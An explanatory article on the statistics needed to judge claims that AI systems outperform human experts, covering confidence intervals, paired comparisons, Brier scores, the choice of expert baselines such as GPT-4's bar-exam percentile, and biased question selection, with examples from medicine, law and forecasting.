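# How Much Evidence It Takes to Claim That an AI Outperforms Human Experts

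## What the claim says, and the statistics needed to judge it

To support a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms human experts, researchers give the same tasks to the system and to a group of professionals, then compare their scores. Such comparisons now cover medical diagnosis, legal work and forecasting, the practice of putting probabilities on future events. Hospitals and investors read them when deciding what to buy. AI developers and governments use similar comparisons to decide whether a system has become capable enough to need stricter safeguards. The claim can be false even if every reported score is correct, either because it is broader than the scores support or because the gap is due to chance.

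On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of a diagnostic system from Microsoft. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reported for Reuters that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The next day Revell (2026) kept the restrictions to generalists and complex cases in the headline *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. By the weekend, ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) no longer specified generalists in its headline, but did include the word "simulated". These are three different claims about one study, and checking any of them requires more than the headline.

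### The five parts of a claim

Evidence can confirm or refute the claim that "AI outperforms experts" only once the claimant specifies the system and how it was run, the experts, the population of questions, the score, and the margin.

The system in the claim is Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a layer of software on top of a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. The layer makes the model act out a panel of physicians who ask questions, order tests and revise their diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the first version of the study, found that this layer raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by 11 percentage points on average. A hospital that typed its cases into the same model without the layer would be using a different system, and probably a worse one.

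The choice of experts matters at least as much. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported in 2025 that the AI solved 85.5% of cases, while 21 practising physicians from the US and the UK solved about 20%. The physicians had restricted access to textbooks and could not confer with colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such resources are part of how medicine works. The 2026 version answers part of this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, against 83% for the AI. The AI's lead is therefore 61 or 47 percentage points, depending on the comparator, which is the group of experts, and the summary of their performance, against which researchers measure the AI. Microsoft did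 not test teams of specialists.

The size of the lead also depends on the questions. The 47-point lead comes from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 325 emergency department records, ICT&health reports 80.3% for the AI and 46.8% for the physicians, a lead of about 34 points. The lead was smaller on these more ordinary cases mainly because the physicians did much better, while the AI did slightly worse.

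The score in this study is the share of final diagnoses that a second AI judged to match the documented one. Other studies use different scoring criteria. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported 67% for an OpenAI model and 55% for physicians, but those figures include diagnoses that were only close to correct.

The last item is the margin, the smallest difference in performance that would matter in practice. Researchers should set it before they see the data. A lead of 47 points would exceed almost any reasonable margin, so the choice of margin deserves more scrutiny when the lead is 6 points.

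In an invented case, an AI and an expert answer the same 100 yes/no questions about whether a patient has a certain disease. The AI gets 70 right and the expert 64. The table changes one part of the claim at a time and keeps the other four the same.

| What changes | AI | Expert side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 right | 64 right | AI ahead |
| System: the AI runs without web search | 61 right | 64 right | Expert ahead |
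| Experts: a majority vote of five replaces the single expert | 70 right | 74 right | Experts ahead |
| Questions: only the 50 that concern children | 32 right | 37 right | Expert ahead |
| Score: a missed disease costs 5 penalty points, a false alarm 1 | 110 penalty points (20 missed, 10 false alarms) | 76 penalty points (10 missed, 26 false alarms) | Expert ahead |
| Margin: only a lead of 10 or more would justify the switch | 70 right | 64 right | AI ahead, by too little to matter |

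Every row is correct, yet someone could use these numbers to write a headline for or against the AI without falsifying any of them.

### How far luck can move a score

Even with all five parts in place, the AI's lead of 70 to 64 may be due to chance in which questions were asked. The 100 questions are a sample from a population, the full set of questions of that kind that the testers could have asked, and the claim is nearly always about the population. Another draw of 100 might have given the AI 66, or 75. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, describes a score as a noisy estimate of the quantity of interest and criticises AI researchers for mostly treating it as an exact measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly argued that tests of language models are experiments, but that the people who run them have largely ignored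 what scientists in other fields know about analysing experiments.

The standard error puts a size on this noise. It is, roughly, the typical distance between the score in one sample and the score over the whole population. For a share of correct answers *p* on *n* independent questions, the formula is

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For the AI this gives √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, and for the expert it gives 4.8. Real tests are often no larger than the invented one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points on HumanEval, a well-known programming test with 164 questions, for a model that gets half of them right. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

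A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about two standard errors (1.96). The AI's interval runs from 61 to 79 and the expert's from 55 to 73. The "95%" means that if researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The two intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. A better test is to compute an interval for the difference. If the AI and the expert had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.6² + 4.8²) = 6.6 points, and the interval around the 6-point lead would run from −7 to 19. That interval extends well to either side of zero, so the data fit both an AI that is far better than the expert and one that is several points worse.

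Published intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical pipelines for testing language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the invented AI, its true interval would be 70 plus or minus 15 to 22 points, instead of 9. The error has at least two possible causes. First, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer differently each time it is run. *evalci* notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Second, questions can come in clusters. Ten questions about one patient's file carry less information than ten questions about ten patients, but the simple formula above treats them as equal.

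### Comparing on the same questions

The AI and the expert answered the same 100 questions, and both tend to get the hard ones wrong. The calculation with two separate sets of questions ignores this information. A paired comparison uses it by taking the difference between their scores on each question.

Suppose the AI and the expert were both right on 54 questions and both wrong on 20. Only the AI was right on another 16, and only the expert was right on another 10. The AI therefore scored 70 and the expert 64. The 74 questions on which they did equally well give no reason to prefer either of them, so the comparison depends on the other 26, of which the AI got 16 right and the expert 10.

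If the AI and the human experts were equally good, each of those 26 questions would be like a coin toss, with either side equally likely to come out ahead. Twenty-six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 10, in either direction, about 33% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so the AI's 16 to 10 lead is not close to statistically significant.

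A p-value of 0.33 does not mean that there is a 33% chance that the AI is no better, and a high p-value does not show that the AI and the expert are equally good, which takes a separate test. A reader should also check whether the p-value is two-sided, as here, or one-sided, which counts only splits in one direction and would be 0.16 for the same answers. One-sided values are common in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for a comparison between a system from the company Cassi AI and superforecasters, people whose record places them among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the tested direction, about four times in ten.

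Pairing also narrows the interval. With the 54, 20, 16 and 10 above, the standard error of the difference falls from 6.6 points to 5.1, and the interval becomes −4 to 16. How much pairing helps depends on how often the AI and the expert are right on the same questions. If the AI had been right on every question the expert got right, plus six more, the split would have been 6 to 0 and the p-value 0.03. If they had never both missed the same question, the split would have been 36 to 30 and the p-value about 0.54. The totals are 70 and 64 in all three cases, so a study that reports only the totals leaves out numbers that a reader needs.

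In a paired comparison, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tested ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals led by 1.25 points per question on the platform's head-to-head scale. The 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and the one-sided p-value was 0.247. The lead was small relative to the variation between questions, so the result does not settle which side was the better forecaster.

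When comparing two AI models, researchers can also average each model's answers over many runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that combining pairing with averaging can cut an error of 4 points to 1 or 2. Human experts seldom answer the same question twice, and would remember it if they did, so in a comparison with experts, averaging helps only with the AI's answers.

A false positive is a finding of a difference that does not exist. The 0.05 convention limits false positives to one in twenty among studies where there is no true difference. A false negative is a failure to detect a true difference. Power is the probability that a study detects a true difference of a stated size, so studies with low power produce many false negatives.

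The invented test has very little statistical power. Suppose the AI's true lead, across all questions of this kind, is 6 points, and the AI and the experts disagree on about a quarter of questions. A test of 100 questions would give a 95% interval that excludes zero only about one time in five, and it would take several hundred questions to make detection likely. With 100 questions, the observed lead has to reach about 10 points for the interval to exclude zero, so the studies that do detect this AI's advantage will also exaggerate it. Such small tests are common. *evalci* cites 2020 work showing that many standard language test sets lack the power to detect the improvements that papers report on them.

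### The Brier score

Forecasters give probabilities, and counting right answers suits them badly. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, "85% right" means nothing until one knows how hard the questions were, since anyone can predict that the sun will rise. Forecasting studies mostly use the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 80%:

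- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Easy questions produce low scores for everybody, so the Brier score is also useful mainly for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions or whose scores have been adjusted for difficulty.

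The Brier score penalizes misplaced confidence, which can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. If the AI gave all its answers to the 100 questions with 100% certainty, its 30 wrong answers would add 1 point each, for an average score of 0.30. If the expert put 70% on each answer, the 64 right answers would add 0.09 each and the 36 wrong ones 0.49 each, for an average of 0.234. Lower scores are better, so the expert would rank above the AI despite answering fewer questions correctly.

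Differences between good forecasters are small on this scale compared with the noise. For example, suppose one forecaster always says 80% for events that each have a true probability of 80%, while a rival always says 70%. When the event happens, the better forecaster gains 0.05 on the rival. When it does not, which is one time in five, the better forecaster loses 0.15. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation is 0.08, eight times as large. After 100 questions, the standard error is 0.008 and the 95% interval would typically run from about −0.006 to 0.026. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds would therefore often fail to show a significant lead over a rival who is always off by ten percentage points.

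Actual disputes are over gaps of about this size. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the gap between answering 50% to everything and the best human forecasters at 0.13 on Metaculus, and at 0.04 for sports betting markets. In early 2026 superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017, which Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of AI progress. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on prediction market questions, found that the median superforecaster forecast beat the market price by 0.0173, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the true advantage could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

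Some published claims rest on much less evidence. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a comparison on 177 questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952, a gap of 0.0018. If the results varied as much between questions as in the invented case, the standard error would be 0.006, more than three times the gap. The model's score also included Platt scaling, a statistical correction that adjusts stated probabilities to fit past results. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, so the winner depended on whether the system tested included the correction.

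### Three claims under one headline

A headline such as "AI outperforms doctors" can mean that the AI did better on a particular test, that it does better on that kind of question in general, or that it is better at a doctor's job.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the first two in its *New Report* of February 2026. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The AI scored 70 and the expert 64 on these particular questions, and the only uncertainty about benchmark accuracy is whether they would answer the same way again. The interval from −4 to 16 is for the difference in generalized accuracy, where it also matters that the testers might have drawn other questions. This makes intervals for generalized accuracy wider,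 and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on questions of that type. Most writers who report a single accuracy figure do not specify which kind they mean.

Generalizing from the test of Microsoft's system to questions of the same kind is fairly safe as far as sampling error is concerned. With 304 cases and 83.2% correct, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance in the selection of cases can't explain a 47-point lead. But these are puzzling cases that a journal chose to publish, worked up by individual generalists in a simulation. A larger sample of such cases would shrink the standard error further but wouldn't remove that limitation.

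The claim that an AI is better at the job is a claim about patients. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an article that the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They argued that in the cognitive part of medicine, AI alone would probably give better care than doctors alone or doctors and AI together. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies they relied on were simulations. The objection has force because a simulation can support the first two claims and still leave out treatment, follow-up and what the patient forgets to mention. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with its system and researchers will compare the system's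 assessments with physicians'.

An AI can also be better at a job without being measurably better on the questions. Astral Codex Ten reports on a founder whose forecasting system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Yet according to the same article, the best bots and the best human forecasters are too close in accuracy to tell apart. It attributes the bots' advantage partly to stamina, since a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

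## Which experts the AI is compared with

Whether an AI outperforms experts can depend on which experts it is compared with or how their answers are combined into one score. On the invented test above, the AI got 70 of 100 questions right. Suppose five experts took the same test and got 54, 59, 64, 67 and 76 right. The AI beat their average of 64 but lost to the best expert. If the panel's majority vote got 74 right, the AI also lost to the majority vote, even though it outscored four of the panel's five members.

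### Average, best, panel and team

A comparison with the average expert suits a patient or client who has to take whichever professional is available, but it hides how much the professionals differ. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from an AI. The AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 pairings. That figure would result if every professor lost three pairings in four, or if four professors won all of theirs and the other twelve lost all of theirs, in which case the best professors would be far better than the AI. Distinguishing between these cases requires separate results for each professor.

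*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) gives such a breakdown, grouping general practitioners by years of experience (more than ten, five to ten, and less than five). On written cases, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, only matched the least experienced group. Newer models have long overtaken DeepSeek-R1, but the design is worth copying because a single average over all the doctors would not have shown which of them the model could match.

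*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) instead compared models with the best experts, the top human scorers in Indian legal exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers on all four exams with objective marking, on three of them by 14 to 25 points on average. On written papers, however, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total, by 9 to 50 points. The top scorer in a national exam is very hard to beat, much harder than the best of five volunteers. Part of the best volunteer's lead is also luck, so the expert with 76 would probably do somewhat worse on 100 new questions. Researchers can remove the luck by choosing the best expert on one half of the questions and counting only that expert's score on the other half.

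The median expert is the person with the middle score, which is 64 in the example, while the median of a panel is the middle answer to each question, which researchers score as if one person had given it. Like the majority vote, the panel median is usually more accurate than most of the panel's members. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies define "superforecaster level" as the accuracy of several experts' combined forecasts, so an AI can fall short of that level and still be more accurate than most superforecasters.

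Members of a team talk to each other, unlike members of a panel. They can pool what they know and catch each other's mistakes, but they can also persuade each other of a wrong answer. The physicians in Microsoft's study could not confer, so they were not a team in this sense.

Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of comparisons between AI and humans, includes office tasks for AI agents and household tasks for robots on which the human score is assumed to be 100% because people do these tasks routinely. People sometimes fail at routine tasks, so this assumption makes the AI look worse than a measured baseline would.

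### Why a panel is harder to beat than its members

Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.11. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The averaged forecast does better than the forecasters do on average, and it would have done so by the same 0.02 if the event had not happened. This always holds for the Brier score:

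average score of the individuals = score of the averaged forecast + variance of the forecasts

The variance is the mean squared distance of the individual forecasts from their average, here 0.02. It is zero only if everybody gives the same forecast, so averaging never does worse than a randomly chosen member and helps most when the members disagree. The median lacks this exact guarantee, but it has much the same effect in practice and is less sensitive to one extreme forecast.

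Over many questions the gain can be large compared with the gaps in dispute. Suppose each of ten forecasters typically misses the true probability by 15 percentage points. The misses add 0.15² = 0.0225 to each forecaster's expected Brier score. If the ten missed independently of each other, averaging would cut this to about 0.002. In reality forecasters read the same news and tend to miss in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.4 between any two forecasters' misses, the panel's penalty is

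0.0225 × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 0.010

With these invented but plausible figures, the panel therefore leads its typical member by about 0.012. In early 2026 the superforecasters, scored on their panel's median forecast, led the best language models by 0.017. Averaging alone would account for most of a lead that size. An AI with a penalty of 0.015 would beat the typical member and lose to the panel. A panel of a hundred would add little, because averaging cannot remove the error that everyone shares.

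In an October 2025 comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), a user called aog raised this objection, saying it was "a bit unfair" to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. Aog proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The Metaculus test described above, which compared a team of bots with ten professionals, is close to the second of these. Combining AI forecasts may help less than combining human ones, since repeated runs of one model share most of their errors.

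Whether a comparison is fair depends on what the AI would replace. A company that already pays for a panel's median forecast gains nothing from an AI that beats only the individual members. But a patient who would otherwise see one tired doctor at night might well benefit from an AI that does worse than a committee of specialists. A developer can make a model look good by choosing to compare it with individual experts, and a company that sells panel forecasts can make the same model look bad by choosing a panel.

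### The bar exam claim

An AI's percentile is the share of a group, called the reference population, that scored lower than the AI. The same score can have different percentiles in different populations.

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI placed that score in the top 10% of test takers and the score of GPT-4's predecessor near the bottom 10%. The next day, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also placed GPT-4 at the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School, which was also connected to the research, placed the same result in the top 15%. OpenAI and Illinois Tech did not specify which test takers they meant.

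The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the bar exam, does not publish official percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports finding no source for GPT-4's percentile in OpenAI's report. The researchers who ran the test for OpenAI mentioned a percentile chart in a footnote to their draft paper. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

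But most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median February score was about 264, against 282 in July. GPT-4 scored 298, which is about 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median. The table gives Martínez's percentiles for GPT-4 in four populations.

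| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 68th percentile is the best supported of the corrections because it comes from a published July chart. But about 23% of July candidates are still repeaters, who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Nobody publishes the distribution for first-timers alone, so Martínez assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 points and estimated its width from New York's pass rate. The result implies a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which is higher than 62% of the scores on that curve.

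The same curve gives GPT-4's percentile among those who passed. Of 1,000 first-timers, about 300 would score less than 270, the most common pass mark, another 320 would score between 270 and GPT-4's 298, and 380 would score higher. GPT-4 beats 620 of the 1,000, but only 320 of the 700 who passed, or about 46%. Martínez's table gives the 45th percentile and the abstract gives the 48th. GPT-4's essay percentile falls furthest because its 140 points were just above Martínez's essay cut-off of 135, so removing the candidates below 135 removes most of those it had beaten.

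Later accounts of a study can also misstate the comparison group. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* gave GPT-4's rank among first-time takers as the 48th percentile, but that was its rank among those who passed.

Martínez also questioned the 298 points themselves. A repeat of the multiple-choice test gave almost the same result, with 75.6% correct against 75.7% in the original. The essay marks are less certain. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the original study, reports that two of its authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the essays by comparing them with good answers published by state bars. They had neither the official grading guidelines nor the training that bar graders receive. If their marks were 9 points too generous, the essays would be at the 24th percentile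 among first-timers instead of the 42nd.

A small change in score changes a candidate's percentile a lot near the middle of the distribution, where most candidates score. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* reports that GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a detailed one that included worked examples. These results are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among those who passed.

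Katz and Bommarito rejected the correction. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason justifies comparing GPT-4 with February candidates. Martínez's July chart is also from before the pandemic, since Illinois stopped publishing its charts in 2019.

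The claim that GPT-4 passed is much better supported than the claim about its percentile. A pass mark is fixed and needs no reference population, and GPT-4's score of 298 is well above 273, the highest pass mark in any state that uses the exam. But passing is the minimum required of a new lawyer. No row of the table compares GPT-4 with experienced attorneys, and even the strictest uses people who have just qualified.

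Later models have done better on the multiple-choice half. In a test by Descrybe (2026), a company that sells a competing legal AI, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got about 89% to 94% of 200 questions right, and Descrybe's own system got all of them right. In Japan, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) presents the first language model system to pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in its original format. Language models have done worse on the essays there. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports an average of 25.6 out of 100 from expert graders, though the models tested, such as o3 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old by then.

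Converting a new score into a percentile also requires a new reference population. The average July score on the US multiple-choice test fell from 142.4 in 2025 to 140.7 in 2026 (NCBE, 2026), so the same score now earns a slightly higher percentile. Some states have moved to a new exam with a different scale, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing scores across the two. It also notes that states differ in whom they count as a first-time taker.

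### Conditions that change how well experts do

Equally good experts can get very different scores in different studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, therefore calls on developers to state how many experts took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

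Experts do worse outside their specialty, so testing them there favours the AI. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two specialists in internal medicine on 79 emergency-room patients in Boston. Emergency physicians might have done better at triage, the first assessment on arrival, where the AI's lead was largest. But even they might have found the task unusual, because the physicians wrote second-opinion lists of possible diagnoses and did not make decisions in real time, as the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Researchers create the opposite bias when they send every case to a leading specialist in that exact disease, because few patients ever see one. Reporting scores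 by specialty reveals either problem.

Experts who are paid the same for careless and careful answers may not try very hard, which also favours the AI. Similarly, as Martínez notes, bar exam candidates gain little professionally from scoring above the pass mark, so a high percentile partly reflects other people's decision to stop studying. Large bonuses for accuracy can have the opposite effect, making experts work more carefully than they normally do for clients. Researchers can pay a random half of the experts for accuracy and see whether they score higher than the rest. If that is too expensive, the time experts spend on each question is a rough measure of effort.

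A time limit lowers human scores but hardly affects a model that answers in seconds. Bar candidates have 1 minute 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question and 30 minutes for each essay. Such limits are reasonable if the job imposes them too, as triage does, but a lawyer advising on a contract can usually take another hour. Giving some experts twice as long would show how much of the AI's lead is due to the time limit.

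Barring experts from using tools usually favours the AI as well. EconoTimes reported that in the 2026 version of Microsoft's study, physicians did better with textbooks and online sources than without them. People take the bar exam closed-book, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it "open-book" because it absorbed so much text in training. Tools do not always help much, though. On five cases about managing a patient's treatment, the median score was 34% for physicians with conventional resources and 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and the newer o1-preview scored 86%. The best check is to let experts use whatever they use at work, including AI if they use it, and to report their scores with and without AI.

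Practice with the test format can favour either side. Bar candidates often take courses for this one exam, which makes them look stronger than they would on unfamiliar legal questions. Physicians in an experiment, however, may never have seen the scoring scheme. If graders give a point for each relevant item, a doctor who writes down only the two steps that matter will score lower than a model that lists twelve. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response by allenlimd to the published version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, praised the emergency-room experiment but argued that the model's 55-point lead on the management cases "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". The AI's version of the test may also be easier. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately because this produced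 more detailed answers, while human candidates get all the parts at once. Giving both sides identical questions and a practice round with the scoring scheme would remove most of this bias.

Drop-out can also bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose 40 doctors start a test. The 20 who finish average 70%, and the 20 who give up averaged 58% before leaving. An AI that scores 67% does worse than the finishers but better than the full group, whose average is 64%. If the busiest and most capable doctors leave, the bias favours the AI instead. Counting unanswered questions as wrong also lowers the human score relative to the AI's, unless the AI leaves just as many blank. Brodeur and colleagues counted blanks as wrong for both sides, but it hardly mattered, since one physician left two of 237 answers blank and the AI left one. Researchers should report how many experts started and finished,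 and compare the early answers of those who left with the early answers of those who stayed.

### Experts from an earlier study

Testing experts is expensive, so researchers often test only the AI and take the human scores from an earlier study. These scores are called historical controls, and they make up most of the "baseline of hundreds of physicians" in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. The largest group was 553 practitioners who had estimated the probability of various diseases, and 61 of them were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The physicians' scores on the management cases also came from an earlier study.

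One problem with historical controls is that the graders change. Two physicians graded o1-preview's answers to the management cases with the old scoring scheme, but other people had graded the earlier physicians. If the new graders were more lenient, the AI scored higher relative to the physicians than it should have. The new graders also saw only the AI's answers, so they could not grade blind. They agreed with each other, but both may have been lenient. They could also have been stricter than the earlier graders, which would have put the AI at a disadvantage. Researchers can check for bias in either direction by mixing some of the earlier physicians' answers with the AI's and having the new graders score them all without knowing the source.

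Leniency matters more when the AI's lead is small. Ten points of leniency could not explain a gap between 86% and 34%. On another set of six diagnostic cases, the AI's estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was 20 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.4 to 40.9). Ten points of leniency would account for half of that lead.

Historical controls also get out of date. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Forecasting Research Institute still measures new models against a "frozen human baseline" from 2024. The problem is real, because old scores favour the AI if professionals have since improved, perhaps by using AI themselves, and favour the humans if professionals have got worse, as the latest bar exam averages suggest can happen. Testing even a small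 group of current experts on the same questions would show whether the old scores still hold.

The emergency-room experiment avoided these problems by testing the AI and physicians together. The physicians worked from the same records as the AI, and the graders could not tell human from AI for about 84% of the answers. But the experiment included only two physicians. When the emergency physician first saw the patient, o1 included the right or a very close diagnosis in 69.6% of cases, against 60.8% and 50.6% for the two physicians. The gap between the two physicians was larger than the gap between the better one and the AI, so a different pair could have changed the result considerably. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), one of the researchers cites "our very large physician baseline" and another stresses that the model works on real emergency-room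 data. Both statements are fair, but they refer to different experiments. The large group of physicians answered written cases, and only two physicians were compared with the AI on real patients' records.

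## Which questions are asked

Even when the experts are well chosen, the result can depend on which questions are asked. In the invented test above, the AI scored higher than the experts overall but lower on the questions about children.

### What the questions are a sample of

Testers take their questions from available sources, such as a journal's published cases, old exam papers or a forecasting website. They cannot sample at random from all the questions that patients, clients or governments might ask, because nobody has a list of them. Strictly speaking, their results therefore generalize only to other questions that the same source would have supplied.

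The distinction between benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions of a test) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions) comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST (2026). Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it also depends on which questions the testers drew. Suppose the AI in the invented test always gets 60 of the 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time, so its benchmark accuracy is 70%. Only the last 20 questions can change its score from one run to the next, and they give a standard error of √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 points. For generalized accuracy, the testers might also have drawn more or fewer of the questions that the AI always gets right, which adds a standard error of 4.0 points. Variances add, so the total is √(2.2² + 4.0²) = 4.6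 points, the same as the simple formula gave earlier.

Running the test ten times and averaging would cut the 2.2 points to 0.7. It would leave the 4.0 points unchanged, because repeating the same questions gives no information about other questions. According to NIST, the simple formula is therefore valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also used the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical tool that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form it gives every AI an ability and every question a difficulty:

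log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one. An AI with an ability of 0.85 has a 70% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, a 46% chance at difficulty 1 and an 86% chance at difficulty −1. Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. They are correct only if the fitted model's assumptions about the questions hold, and the method offers some ways to check those assumptions.

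Mixed models also show differences that an average hides. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, solving word problems about tables and judging whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions but less when a model answered the same question again. New questions would therefore add more precision to the estimate for the table problems, and repeated runs would add more to the estimate for the arguments.

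GPQA-Diamond's question writers labeled their questions by difficulty, from undergraduate to expert level, but the labels barely predicted how hard the questions were for the language models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

None of these methods can repair a biased source of questions, and neither can a larger sample from the same source.

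### How selection favours one side

If people and models struggle with different questions, choosing questions for their difficulty puts one side at a disadvantage. Suppose a new AI and an expert each get 700 of 1,000 questions right. To make the test harder, the test makers keep only the 400 questions that an older AI got wrong. Because AI models tend to make similar mistakes, those 400 include 250 of the new AI's 300 errors but only 150 of the expert's. The expert now scores 63% and the new AI 38%, although they did equally well on the full set. If the test makers had instead kept the questions that other experts got wrong, the AI would probably have scored higher than the expert. Outscoring experts on questions chosen because experts got them wrong is therefore weak evidence that an AI is better in general.

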